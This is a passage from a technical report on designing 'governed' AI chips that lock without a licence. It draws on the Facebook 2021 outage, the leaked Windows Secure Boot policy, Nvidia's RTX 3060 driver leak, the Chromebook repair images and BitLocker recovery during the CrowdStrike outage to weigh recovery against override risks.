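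Facebook's DNS servers, which translate website names into numerical addresses, then made the outage worse. They were designed to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, on the assumption that their own connection was faulty. They all lost contact at once and withdrew, although they still worked. A governed chip that locks whenever it loses contact with its regulator could fail in the same way. The rule would be reasonable for one suspicious chip, but a network fault could lock thousands of honest owners' chips at once.

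The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools that Facebook's engineers would normally have used to investigate. They could not connect through the out-of-band network either, and Facebook has not explained why. Metz (2021) guessed in *FB Outage AAR I*, part of a discussion among network engineers, that staff had relied on DNS to find the addresses of the out-of-band equipment. If so, access to the out-of-band network depended on DNS, which that network was supposed to help repair.

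Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, but security procedures delayed them. The buildings were hard to enter, and the company had chosen equipment that was difficult to modify even with physical access. Janardhan acknowledged that these protections slowed the recovery, but thought better everyday security was worth a slower response to a rare failure.

Facebook benefited from the extra security but also bore the losses from the delay. With a governed chip, the public would get much of the benefit of a secure enclosure or a strict approval process, while the owner would bear most of the losses from a long lockdown. A regulator might therefore accept delays that an owner would not. The two would need to agree in advance on how long an emergency unlock could take.

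A data centre could prepare by keeping its management network usable from inside the building when all outside connections are down. Staff would need a local list of BMC addresses, passwords that work without a remote login service, and copies of the current signed firmware. They could then use one computer to send all the servers the licences that a courier brought. Without that network, 20 technicians spending five minutes per server would need about 52 hours to get through 12,500 servers. A dishonest employee would also have access to the local passwords and firmware, which is another reason for the chip to check everything it receives.

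After Facebook repaired the network, it could not safely restart everything at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook's engineers brought services back gradually, drawing on "storm" drills in which the company had practised large failures, though never the loss of its whole backbone.

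Unlocking a large group of AI chips could cause a similar surge. Petrie and Aarne say one Nvidia B200 can draw up to 1,200 watts, so 100,000 of them could draw 120 megawatts if they all started work at once. The BMCs could turn the servers on a few racks at a time, or the licence issuer could send licences in batches. The issuer would then need to know which servers ran the cooling and network controls, so that it could unlock the chips in a workable order.

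## Maker-signed tools that lifted restrictions: Windows, GeForce and Chromebook

A chip that checks every signature correctly will still run anything its maker has signed. Besides the firmware they sell, makers sign test versions with some checks switched off for engineers, and tools for repair technicians that work when a machine won't start. An owner who gets hold of one of these can lift a restriction without stealing a key or finding a flaw in a boot ROM. This happened with Windows devices in 2016, Nvidia graphics cards in 2021 and Google's Chromebook laptops in 2023.

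### A Windows policy without a device ID

On many desktop PCs, the owner can switch Secure Boot off. Microsoft did not allow this on Windows phones and some tablets, so they could start only an operating system that Microsoft had signed. Microsoft created Secure Boot policies for people who developed or refurbished these devices and sometimes needed to run other code. These policies are small signed files that change what a device checks as it starts.

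*Secure Golden Key Boot*, by the security researcher slipstream, explains how the policies worked. The boot manager, a program that runs early in Windows startup, looks for a policy and verifies its signature. If it finds no valid policy, it uses a built-in one that forbids test signing, a mode in which the device accepts code that Microsoft has not signed. Any policy that allowed test signing was supposed to contain the ID of a single device, and the boot manager would reject it on any other. slipstream had several of these policies, which differed only in their device IDs and signatures.

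While developing a 2016 version of Windows 10, Microsoft added supplemental policies, which the boot manager would merge into a full policy under certain conditions. These policies contained no device ID. They also lacked the usual prohibitions, because the full policy would supply those.

Older boot managers did not check the conditions. Because the supplemental policy had a valid signature and no device ID to compare, they loaded it as if it were a full policy. It replaced the built-in policy, which removed the ban on test signing. Tsai (2016), in *Microsoft Leaks Its Golden Key*, quotes Matthew Garrett's explanation that even a policy that only enabled one feature would remove all the other restrictions.

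According to Microsoft (2016), an attacker needed administrator rights or physical access to install the policy. The attacker could then load test-signed programs and drivers and bypass a Secure Boot check used by BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption.

Accounts differ on how the policy became public. BetaNews' *Microsoft creates Secure Boot backdoor, leaks golden keys* reported that Microsoft had accidentally shipped it on retail versions of Windows. Bisson, in *Microsoft rushes to fix issue that unlocks devices protected by Secure Boot*, wrote that the policy was not on commercial products and that someone had leaked it online.

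Accounts also differ on which devices were at risk. Microsoft told Threatpost that the technique did not apply to desktop or enterprise PCs (*Microsoft Mistakenly Leaks Secure Boot Key*), but its security bulletins list ordinary versions of Windows 8.1, Windows 10 and Windows Server among the affected software. The policy mattered most on phones and tablets, whose owners had no other way to turn Secure Boot off.

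Many reports, including Hackett's (2016) *Uh-oh! Microsoft Leaks ‘Golden Keys’ to Windows Devices*, called the policy a "golden key". slipstream presented the case as a warning to the FBI, which earlier that year had asked Apple to weaken the security of an iPhone. In *What does the MS Secure Boot Issue teach us about key escrow?*, Shostack (2016) replied that the case had no lessons for that debate. As far as Shostack could tell, no key had leaked, and the fault was in how Windows decided what a signed file was allowed to do.

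If Microsoft's private key had leaked, anyone who had it could have signed new policies at will, and Microsoft would have had to replace the key. Because only a policy file leaked, people who had it couldn't sign others, and Microsoft could try to block that one file. But for an owner who only wants to escape a restriction, a file that switches off the signature checks is about as useful as the key.

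### Why two patches were not enough

slipstream and another researcher, my123, reported the problem to Microsoft in March or April 2016. By slipstream's account, Microsoft first declined to fix it, then changed its mind in June or July and paid them a reward.

The first patch, on 12 July, used a block list for the affected policies, but slipstream found that the list covered most of them, not all. Older boot managers did not check the list and still had valid signatures, so an attacker could replace a new boot manager with an old one and load a blocked policy.

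A second patch from Microsoft (2016), released on 9 August, blocked affected boot managers by adding entries to a list of forbidden programs that each device keeps in its firmware. slipstream compared several boot managers with the new entries and found no matches, but acknowledged that this might have been the wrong comparison. It is therefore unclear how much the patch achieved. BetaNews relayed a report that Microsoft planned a third patch for September.

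Microsoft could send both patches to devices it had already sold, whereas Nintendo could not patch the Tegra X1's boot ROM after sale. But an owner who wanted to unlock a tablet had no reason to install them.

The researchers thought Microsoft could not in practice block every old boot manager, because doing so would also have broken installation discs, recovery partitions and backups. People keep these in case Windows stops working, and each contains the boot manager that was current when it was made. The maker of a governed chip would face the same problem if data centres stored old recovery images. Blocking a flawed image would also disable honest owners' copies, and the owners might not find out until an emergency.

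### Old signatures in 2026

According to Microsoft, malware called BlackLotus later bypassed Secure Boot by restoring an old boot manager with a flaw that the company had since fixed. Microsoft had so many versions to block that it needed a different blocking method.

Limited storage was part of the problem. *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, published by the security company ESET in July 2026, cites a calculation by Red Hat's engineers. PCs typically have 32 kilobytes for the list of forbidden programs and certificates. The response to a flaw called BootHole added 150 program hashes and three certificates, which took up 10 kilobytes and brought the list to almost 15 kilobytes. Two more responses of that size would have exceeded the limit. Microsoft and its partners therefore introduced minimum version numbers, which can exclude every older version with a single entry.

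Version numbers do not help if the program that should check them is out of date. ESET found 11 old boot loaders, some from Linux distributions and diagnostic tools, that Microsoft had signed and never revoked. They could start vulnerable software that newer boot loaders would reject. One was made for exam software from Finland's Matriculation Examination Board, but an attacker could copy any of the 11 to other PCs that trusted the same Microsoft certificate. ESET reported them on 16 February 2026, and Microsoft revoked them on 9 June.

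The certificate expired on 27 June 2026, but that would not have solved the problem, because Secure Boot ignores expiry dates. If it enforced them, PCs with working software might refuse to start on the day a certificate expired. The same reasoning applies to repair tools for governed chips. A tool that never expires will be available whenever the owner needs it, but the owner can also misuse it at any time.

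Revocation can itself cause lockdowns. LWN's *"Something has gone seriously wrong," dual-boot systems warn after Microsoft update* relays reports that a later update to Microsoft's version rules caused problems on computers with both Windows and Linux. One user complained that Microsoft had said the update would not apply to such machines.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. Mining means computing large numbers of hashes, and a card's hash rate is how many it can compute per second. In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced that Nvidia would limit its new card, the GeForce RTX 3060. The driver, the software that controls the card, would detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the hash rate by about half. Miners could buy a separate line of processors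 that did not produce graphics.

The GeForce case is the closest precedent for a governed chip, because Nvidia was limiting what its own chip could compute. The driver had to detect one kind of work and leave the rest alone, as a cap on AI training would. But Nvidia's motive was commercial, the card slowed down rather than locking, and the driver ran on a computer owned by the person it restricted.

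Nvidia first claimed that nobody could hack the software to remove its cryptocurrency mining limit, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. It then said, more carefully, that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented users from removing the limit.

The card went on sale on 25 February, and within three weeks Nvidia had removed the limit by mistake. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, reported on 16 March that a test driver, version 470.05, lacked part of the code for the limit. Nvidia had given the driver to developers and members of Microsoft's Windows testing programme, partly to let them try a new feature for running Linux programs. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limit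 "in some configurations".

Notebookcheck reported that the limit had held the card to 25 million hashes a second and that the test driver restored it to between 45 and 50 million. The card accepted the driver because the driver's signature was genuine. The handshake may have worked as Nvidia described, since nobody had altered the driver.

Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people could still download copies elsewhere, and it had no expiry date, so they could keep using it. Smith estimated that an unrestricted card could earn about $5 a day in profit, enough to repay its $329 list price in 66 days. Miners therefore had good reason to keep the driver and no need to update it.

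The damage was partial because the test driver worked only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux, and because it still contained some other checks. One examined how the card was connected to the computer, which could reveal a machine built for mining. A governed chip could benefit from similar layers of checks, provided that they were in separate pieces of firmware that a single test build could not all replace.

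### A fix for cards not yet made

Nvidia responded by changing the hardware. HotHardware's *GeForce RTX 3060 Could Get GA106-302 GPU Revision* reported, citing a graphics card manufacturer, that a revised chip would not work with the leaked driver. Cards with the revised chip began to ship in mid-May 2021. HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* quotes Nvidia's notes for driver 466.24, which updated the limit and was required for the new cards.

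AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* offers an educated guess about how the new cards worked. Nvidia had probably burned one or two fuses in the chip so that it would reject older firmware. The newer firmware would then require a newer driver, which would enforce the limit. This resembles the rollback protection on game consoles.

Nvidia also began to limit Ethereum mining on newly made versions of three faster cards, the RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, which it had first sold without a limit. Their new firmware required driver version 466.71 or later, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*.

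None of this changed the cards people already owned. NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* said that the lower hash rate of the three faster models applied only to newly made cards, which would have a label on the box. An owner of a first-version RTX 3060 could keep using the card with the leaked driver.

A governed chip's maker might have to do better, because the rules would be meant to cover the chips already in data centres. A licence issuer could refuse to renew a chip's licence until the chip proved it was running approved firmware. This would work only if the leaked firmware could not switch off the licence check.

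Rollback protection alone would not have stopped the leaked driver. Its version number, 470.05, was higher than those of the drivers Nvidia required in May, so it would have passed a check that rejects old versions. If the revised cards rejected it, as HotHardware reported, they must have used a different check or been incompatible with it for another reason. Engineers usually put new features and experimental code into versions ahead of the public release, so the most dangerous build may well have the highest version number.

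A safer arrangement is for engineers to use special development chips and sign their firmware with a separate key that customers' chips do not accept. If a development build leaked, it would not run on a customer's chip, whatever its version number. The maker would still need to guard the development chips, because they would run firmware without the restrictions. It would also need a way to investigate faults that appeared only on a customer's chip, which would again require a repair tool that ordinary chips accept.

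### Chromebook repair images

Schools and companies manage Chromebooks by enrolling them with Google. An administrator can then decide which features the user can access. According to Google's documentation, quoted in The Hacker News' *ChromeOS Devices* (2023), an enrolled device complies with the organisation's policies until someone wipes it or removes it from management.

Repair technicians use a disk image called an RMA (return merchandise authorization) shim to reinstall a Chromebook's operating system and test the machine. Dell's *Chromebook RMA Shim Return Process* explains that the tool also writes the laptop's service tag and other identifying data to a new motherboard. Dell sends the tool on a USB drive with each replacement board, and the technician must return the drive with the faulty board, though this does not prevent someone from copying it first.

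Repair images for many Chromebook models leaked. On 13 January 2023, a group called Mercury Workshop released SH1MMER, which adds its own menu to a leaked image. According to Bitdefender, a user could then remove a Chromebook from management, enroll it again, start it from a USB drive and turn off the check on the main system files, among other things. The altered image still started on a locked Chromebook, so the laptop cannot have verified the parts that SH1MMER changed.

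The most likely user was a student with a school laptop. Mike Hamilton, a security executive who advises school districts, told SC Media that Google would have to modify the Chromebooks' firmware. Binary Defense reported that Google knew about the exploit and was working to address it. Google's later countermeasures are harder to trace than Microsoft's patches or Nvidia's new cards, and it is unclear how many already-sold Chromebooks they protected.

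If a new firmware version rejected the leaked images, it would also reject the identical copies that repair shops already had on their drives, so Google and the laptop makers would have to supply new images. A Chromebook without the new firmware would still accept the old ones.

An organisation could also store the management record on a server. If a Chromebook lost its own record, checking its serial number against the server during setup would still show that it belonged to a school. The student would then have to block that check or use the repair tool to change the serial number.

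Chromebooks are especially exposed because an unmanaged Chromebook is an ordinary, fully working laptop, so erasing the enrolment record removes the restrictions. A chip with the embedded off-switch has the opposite default and does no work without a licence. The maker of a governed chip could extend this default to rules, so that the chip also locks when its ruleset is missing. A repair tool that erased too much would then be useless to a dishonest owner, but an honest owner would need the regulator to restore the rules before the chip could work again.

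### One signature for many devices

The three makers had different products and motives, but their tools had similar weaknesses:

| Tool | Which devices accepted it | Did it expire? | Did a fix reach devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's supplemental policy | Any affected device with an old boot manager | No | Yes, but the researchers thought the patches incomplete |
| Nvidia's test driver | Any first-version RTX 3060, in some configurations | No | No, the revised cards were new |
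| Chromebook repair images | Any Chromebook with the matching circuit board | The leaked copies still worked | Unclear |

None of the tools had to match a particular device's serial number, so one leaked copy worked for everyone with the same model, including people who bought one later. The makers also had no record of who was using the tools. Nvidia could not count the cards running its test driver the way a licence issuer can count the licences it has signed.

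A copied repair tool could unlock every governed chip that accepts it. If a data centre had 100,000 chips of one type and a technician copied a repair image that worked on all of them, the owner could unlock the whole data centre. An outsider could also post the image online, where every other owner of that type of chip could use it.

Makers have practical reasons to build tools this way. A repair shop can use one USB drive on hundreds of laptops without connecting to the maker. The tool will still work if the maker's servers fail or the maker goes out of business, which is when the owner of a governed chip would most need help.

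### Authorizing one repair on one chip

A maker could instead publish a repair image that no chip will run without a separate authorization. Microsoft's original unlock policies went part of the way, because each was meant for one device. A governed chip could add a limit on the number of uses, with an exchange similar to the one in the embedded off-switch:

1. The locked chip enters recovery mode, generates a random number and reports it together with a permanent ID from its fuses.
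2. A technician sends both numbers to the maker or regulator, with a description of the fault.
3. If the signer approves, it signs a message that contains the ID, the random number, the hash of one repair image and a time limit.
4. The chip verifies the signature and checks that the ID, random number and hash all match.
5. The chip erases the random number and runs the repair image.

A different chip would reject the message because its ID wouldn't match, and the same chip would reject it if it were sent again because the chip would have generated a new random number. The hash would have to cover the whole image, or someone could alter the unsigned part, as SH1MMER does.

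The chip should erase the random number before it runs the image. If it waited until the repair had finished, someone could cut the power just before the end and reuse the authorization. An accidental power cut after the number is erased would force the technician to request a new authorization, but that is a smaller problem.

The effect of a leak would be much smaller:

| What gets out | Chips it could unlock in a group of 100,000 | How long it would work |
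|---|---|---|
| A repair image that every chip accepts | 100,000 | Until the maker blocks it on each chip |
| An authorization for one chip, with unlimited uses | 1 | Until the maker blocks it on that chip |
| An authorization for one chip and one use | 1, or none if the technician has already used it | Until the time limit ends |
| The key that signs authorizations | 100,000 | Until every chip stops trusting the key |

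The danger in the last row remains. Binding each authorization to a single chip protects against lost files and careless technicians, but a thief with the signing key could make an authorization for any chip, so k-of-n approval would still be useful.

The time limit also matters. A technician may have to run the AI cores at full load to find a fault, so the repair image might need to allow work that the rules normally block. If the authorization lasted until the next restart, an owner could leave the chip running for months. A limit in clock cycles would be safer. For a two-hour test at two billion cycles a second, the chip would stop after 14.4 trillion cycles.

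Even two hours on 100,000 chips would be a lot of computing, so the repair image should also keep chips from working together. A technician could test a single chip or server without connecting it to the rest of the data centre.

### Making the chip insist on the ID

Microsoft's policies show how a device-bound scheme can fail. Microsoft intended every unlock policy to contain a device ID, but the old boot manager accepted policies that had no ID and checked the ID only when there was one. The protection therefore depended on Microsoft's staff never signing a file that lacked an ID and could serve as an unlock policy, and they eventually signed one.

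The governed chip's boot ROM should reject an authorization with a missing ID, a blank ID or an unfamiliar field. This would make it harder to add features later, because old chips would reject new kinds of message. Microsoft's older boot managers instead ignored the parts they did not recognize, which helps compatibility but is dangerous for anything that lifts a restriction.

Each kind of message should also have its own label or signing key, so that a chip cannot accept a settings file as a repair authorization. The Caliptra bug that let one chip accept another's debug unlock token was a similar mistake. A written rule about device IDs is not enough without tests that present a chip with another chip's authorization and confirm that it is rejected.

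The choice of ID also matters. Dell's repair tool writes the service tag to a new circuit board, so an authorization for that repair could not rely on the tag, because the board does not have one yet. If a technician could change a governed chip's ID, an owner might give 100 chips the same one. The random number would still distinguish them, but records of which chips had needed repair would be unreliable. An ID in the AI chip's own fuses would survive a change of circuit board and would not have to be written during the repair.

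### When 100,000 chips need repair at once

Individual authorizations would be slow to arrange after a faulty update, though signing them would be quick. A service that produced 10,000 signatures a second could sign 100,000 authorizations in ten seconds. Windows computers already use recovery keys unique to each machine, so individual authorization is workable on a large scale.

Deciding which requests to approve would take longer. At five minutes each, 100,000 requests would take about 8,333 hours, or 104 eight-hour days for a team of ten. After a fault that clearly affected every chip, the signer would have to approve a whole list at once. A dishonest owner could add working chips to the list, but each authorization would still name one chip and one repair image, so the signer would have a record to investigate later.

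The signer could cap the number of authorizations it issued in a day. If an owner had 100,000 chips and the cap was 10,000, someone who gained access to the signing service could unlock at most a tenth of the chips before the next day, which might give staff enough time to notice. An honest owner whose chips had all failed would wait ten days for the last of them. The signer could allow a higher cap in an emergency if several parties agreed.

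The owner could not collect authorizations before an outage, because a chip would not generate its random number until it entered recovery mode. Using the predictable counter from one of the embedded off-switch designs instead would make this possible, but the owner could then also use the spare authorizations on chips that had locked for good reason. If each of 100,000 chips had one spare that allowed two hours of unrestricted work, the spares would allow 200,000 chip-hours in total. The signer could reduce this risk by issuing spares only for an image that restores the current firmware, and requiring a fresh authorization for any tool that lets the AI cores run outside the rules.

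## One recovery key per machine: BitLocker and the CrowdStrike outage

BitLocker gives each Windows computer with an encrypted disk its own recovery key, so a thief who steals one key can open only one computer. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows machines at once, and many administrators had to find and enter a different key for each encrypted machine.

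### How BitLocker decides to lock

BitLocker usually relies on a TPM (trusted platform module), a security component inside the computer, to guard the key that decrypts the disk. As the computer starts, each piece of software hashes the next one and records the hash in the TPM. If the record matches the one BitLocker saved earlier, the TPM releases the key and the user sees the normal login screen without typing anything. A company can also require a PIN before the TPM releases the key.

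If a thief starts a different operating system on the machine, the record changes and the TPM withholds the key. Harmless events can also lock the disk. Microsoft's *BitLocker recovery overview* lists entering the wrong PIN too many times and changing the order in which the computer tries its drives. The user then has to enter the machine's recovery key, a 48-digit number.

Microsoft's own updates have triggered BitLocker recovery by mistake. Sims reported in *Windows 10 and 11 update is pushing some users into BitLocker recovery* that the October 2025 update did this mainly on PCs with Intel processors and a low-power standby feature, and that updates in June and July 2024 had caused similar problems. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Windows 11 no longer triggers BitLocker recovery screen* (2026) reports that it happened again in April 2026, on some PCs that had a BitLocker setting Microsoft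 advises against. Users of those PCs had to enter the key only once, and Microsoft fixed the fault in May.

A false alarm does no lasting damage because BitLocker keeps a second encrypted copy of the disk key, which the recovery key can decrypt. FlexHEG's tamper response, by contrast, destroys the chip's only identity key. A maker could keep a copy of that key elsewhere, but anyone who stole the copy could impersonate the chip.

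### Where organisations keep the keys

Windows normally saves a home user's recovery key to their Microsoft account. Companies often keep theirs in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users and computers, or in its cloud equivalent, Entra ID. CrowdStrike's *BitLocker recovery in Microsoft environments using SCCM* (2024) also directs administrators to Configuration Manager, another Microsoft management system. Staff can ask a helpdesk for the key or, in some companies, look it up themselves. On the day of the outage, DeJarnett, an employee of the software company Omnissa, reminded customers in *Recovering BitLocker key for Windows devices impacted by CrowdStrike update* that their staff could retrieve keys on a phone.

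Microsoft cannot recreate a lost recovery key. If the owner can't find it or undo the change that triggered the lock, the only remedy is to reset the computer, which erases the files but leaves a working machine.

A governed chip could not offer a reset as a last resort, as a machine protected by BitLocker can. BitLocker protects data, so a reset can make the machine usable again without exposing the data. A governed chip's lockdown restricts the use of the hardware itself, so a reset that let anyone use the chip again would be an override. If an issuer had reliable copies of 99.9 per cent of the keys for 100,000 chips, 100 chips would have no usable key.

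### The CrowdStrike outage as a recovery problem

CrowdStrike is a security company whose Falcon software watches for attacks on its customers' computers. On 19 July 2024, it distributed a faulty update that made Windows crash during start-up. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services.

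The repair was simple. A technician had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, or in the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate copy of Windows for repairs. The technician then deleted one faulty file and restarted. But a machine that kept crashing could not reliably download the fix, so someone often had to visit it. If its disk was encrypted, they might also need the recovery key before they could delete the file.

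Microsoft posted manual instructions, deployed hundreds of engineers to help customers, and released a repair tool that could run from a USB stick. By 21 July, Microsoft (2024) had extended the tool to offer two methods. The recommended method started a small repair system from the stick and ran the fix automatically. It needed no administrator password, but it did need the recovery key if BitLocker was on. The other method started the computer in safe mode, where someone with an administrator account could run the fix, usually without the recovery key.

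The second method works because the TPM still recognises the computer's own copy of Windows and unlocks the disk. The administrator's password then protects the files. On a computer with a BitLocker PIN, the user still needs the PIN or the recovery key.

Microsoft also added a way to start the repair tool over a network. The broken computer had to be on the same local network segment as the machine supplying the tool, preferably connected by cable. If a computer could use neither USB nor the network, Microsoft suggested reinstalling its software.

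### When the key store goes down too

The University of Adelaide's *University mobilises CrowdStrike solution* (2024) reported that many IT administrators had no access to their recovery keys and so could not recover their machines. The university's researchers worked out a solution and checked it with CrowdStrike and the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency.

In some cases the outage itself made the recovery keys unreachable, according to TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers*. One anonymous administrator wrote online that the company's keys were in a service nobody could log in to because its Active Directory was down. Nobody appears to have counted such cases, and the most specific accounts come from people who did not name their employers. If a server that stores the recovery keys also runs Falcon and BitLocker, the update can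 crash it too, and the key needed to unlock its disk may be stored on that same disk.

On 20 July, CrowdStrike published *Bitlocker recovery without recovery keys* (2024), which it labelled an experimental procedure. A security company's decision to issue untested instructions during an emergency suggests that many customers were stuck.

A simple precaution is to keep an offline copy of the few keys needed to restart the key store. If ten servers ran the store, a sheet of paper with their ten keys would be enough to restart it, and the store could then supply the rest. Someone who stole the paper would still need to reach one of the ten servers. For governed chips, the issuer should also run the store only on machines that the chips' firmware updates could not stop.

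### Barcodes and a file of every key

The update crashed hundreds of PCs and at least 100 servers at Grant Thornton Australia, an accounting firm. The firm had its recovery keys and repaired the servers by hand, but it considered giving staff the keys for their PCs too risky, according to Cybersecurity Reads (2024), a blog that reposted The Register's report. Rob Woltz, a senior systems engineer, also thought it was a bad idea to read 48-character keys aloud to people who were already stressed.

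Woltz remembered that a PC treats a barcode scanner as a keyboard while starting up. According to Slashdot's *How a Cheap Barcode Scanner Helped Fix CrowdStrike'd Windows PCs*, Woltz and colleagues wrote a script that turned the stored keys into barcodes. Scanning them avoided typing errors, and TechSpot reported that the company was running again within a few hours.

CrowdStrike's *Building Falcon Windows Host Recovery ISOs* (2024) describes an optional tool that exports an organisation's recovery keys from Active Directory or Entra ID into a single file. An administrator can build this file into a repair image, which then finds and enters the right key for each computer automatically. Technicians no longer have to look up keys, but anyone who copies a USB stick containing the image has the key to every computer in the file.

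### Recovery tools since the outage

Directions on Microsoft (2024), an independent analyst firm, argued that the outage had exposed a general weakness in Microsoft's tools, which gave customers little help in recovering machines with BitLocker. It also warned that Windows 11 would soon turn on encryption automatically after clean installations, including at companies that had not planned how to manage the keys.

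Microsoft has since added quick machine recovery. According to Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery*, a computer that repeatedly fails to start opens the recovery environment, connects to the internet and checks Windows Update for a fix. If Microsoft has published one, the computer installs it and restarts. If the fix fails, the process repeats. An administrator can also set a computer to keep checking at intervals if it finds no fix.

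The feature could have saved much of the labour in 2024, because nobody has to visit the computer or type a key. But Microsoft describes it as best-effort, and it is off by default on the company-managed PCs that most need it. It works only over a wired network or a Wi-Fi network with an ordinary password. Administrators can store the Wi-Fi password in advance, but they then have another secret to protect.

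Point-in-time restore, which became generally available in 2026, returns a whole PC to an earlier state. Windows saves a restore point each day by default and keeps it for up to 72 hours. Campus Technology's *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11* (2026) reports that someone at the computer must still start the restore and, if necessary, enter the recovery key. Microsoft plans to let administrators start it remotely. Like a factory reset, such a restore could remove a rule from a governed chip if the rule was less than three days old.

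Administrators can also send repair scripts to the recovery environment from a central service, according to Windows Central's *Windows 11 is getting a new point-in-time restore feature*. Another tool, which Microsoft was testing in 2026, downloads and reinstalls Windows when the installed copy will not start.

All of these tools need a working recovery environment. *Wouldn't it be nice if we finally had real controls*, a blog post by the software vendor Patch My PC, describes an October update that stopped the keyboard and mouse from working in recovery on many computers. If an update broke both normal start-up and the recovery environment, the owner would need a USB stick or a technician, as in 2024.

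### BitUnlocker: four flaws in the recovery environment

The recovery environment must be able to open an encrypted disk to repair it without asking for a key. In 2025, two Microsoft security researchers, Alon Leviev and Netanel Ben Simon, examined whether a thief could exploit that access. *BitUnlocker* (Leviev, 2025) reports four flaws that let someone with physical access to a computer read its encrypted data.

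Microsoft had made three changes so that the recovery environment would work with BitLocker:

1. It moved the recovery environment to an unencrypted part of the disk, because a computer that could not decrypt its main disk would otherwise be unable to load the repair tools.
2. It made the computer compare the recovery environment's hash with a trusted value. If they match, the main disk unlocks automatically. If someone has altered the environment, the disk stays locked.
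3. It made the disk lock again when a user opens a risky tool such as the command prompt. The user must then enter the recovery key.

The recovery environment read some files from unencrypted parts of the disk while the disk was unlocked. A thief could change those files to get past the encryption. Before BitLocker, this weakness hardly mattered, because someone with the computer could read the disk anyway.

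In one flaw, the computer verified a genuine recovery image but started a different one. This resembles the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw that NCC Group found in Caliptra. Two other BitLocker flaws let an attacker misuse trusted programs to reach the unlocked disk. The fourth made the recovery environment read its instructions from the wrong part of the disk and remove the encryption.

Microsoft fixed all four in its July 2025 updates, before Leviev and Ben Simon presented them at security conferences in August. Leviev also recommends a BitLocker PIN, so that the disk stays locked until someone types it. But in the CrowdStrike outage, a PIN could prevent administrators from using the safe-mode repair without a recovery key. Someone also has to enter the PIN whenever the computer starts.

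Leviev also recommends a setting that blocks older, vulnerable start-up software. The setting matters because a tool released after the fixes could return a patched computer to vulnerable software and reach its encrypted disk, according to a notice on an Azerbaijani government site, *New “BitUnlocker” attack targeting BitLocker encryption on Windows 11 discovered*. One reader told Leviev that the procedure for turning the setting on was long and error-prone, and worried that the computer would not start afterwards. The procedure also involves updating recovery media.

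A year later, *Windows 11's June Patch Tuesday closes an intentional BitLocker backdoor* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that Microsoft had patched another flaw, YellowKey, which gave access to files on encrypted disks. The flaw would have exposed the same files whether it was intentional, as the headline states, or a mistake.

A governed chip's recovery mode should treat every file outside protected memory as untrusted, including settings that seem unrelated to permissions. BitLocker's recovery environment has to unlock the disk because the broken file is on it, but a chip that only needs new firmware could receive that firmware while its AI cores stay locked.

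### The labour cost of 100,000 keys

Entering a separate recovery key on each of 100,000 governed chips, at five minutes per chip, would take 8,333 staff-hours, the same as reviewing that many repair requests. Fifty technicians working eight hours a day would need nearly 21 days. If they had to type 48 digits per chip and mistyped one digit in 1,000, they would get nearly 5 per cent of the keys wrong on the first attempt.

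Five minutes may be too low. Microsoft's *Recovery options in Windows* gives a typical recovery time of 30 minutes to two hours per PC, although a technician can start recovery on one machine and move to another while it runs. At 30 minutes of attention each, 100,000 chips would take 50,000 staff-hours.

Most of the time saved comes from handling more than one chip at a time. One five-minute visit per eight-chip server would cut the work to about 1,042 hours. If the BMCs delivered the keys automatically and only 1 per cent of the chips needed a visit, the work would fall to 83 hours. The hardware would still need time to recover, about 33 hours for all 12,500 servers if 125 could recover at once and each batch took 20 minutes.

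| How the keys reach the chips | Staff time | Keys that whoever or whatever delivers them holds at once |
|---|---|---|
| A technician enters one key at a time | 8,333 hours | 1 |
| A technician brings the keys for one server | 1,042 hours | 8 |
| A technician uses a USB stick with the keys for 125 servers | 1,042 hours | 1,000 |
| A central service sends the keys through the BMCs | 83 hours, if 1 per cent of chips need a visit | Up to 100,000 |

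In this example, the USB stick saves the technician a trip to the key store before each visit, but it doesn't reduce the number of visits. If a technician lost the stick, whoever found it would have keys for 1 per cent of the chips.

### Making the key store less worth stealing

Giving each chip a separate key limits the damage from a single leak only while the keys are stored separately. Written as plain digits, 100,000 recovery keys take up 4.8 megabytes, small enough to email. Someone who copied that file would have much the same power as someone with a master key. Automatic delivery makes theft easier, because the key store must be connected to a network and release keys without a person checking each request.

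A stolen list of recovery keys would be more dangerous for governed chips than for laptops. A thief with BitLocker keys still needs the computers or their disks, whereas the owner of a governed chip already has the hardware and lacks only the key. For the same reason, the owner could not be the one to run the key store, although companies do this with BitLocker. The maker or regulator would have to run it, so honest owners would depend on someone else's service during an outage.

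An issuer could keep the store offline and connect it only in an emergency. If starting it took six hours, the 33-hour recovery would take 39, which may be acceptable for a rare event. The issuer could also divide the keys among ten separate stores, so that one theft would expose only 10,000 chips, or require several people to approve a large release. Each measure adds something that could fail while the chips are locked.

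Changing a key after each use would help protect against copies left on USB sticks and in technicians' notes. According to Microsoft's *Recover a BitLocker-encrypted drive*, a BitLocker recovery password typically stays the same, so a copy can work for years. If a chip accepted each key only once, it would need a new key after each recovery, and the issuer would have to record that key reliably or the next lockdown could be permanent. One-use keys would not protect against someone who copied the issuer's stored keys before they were used.

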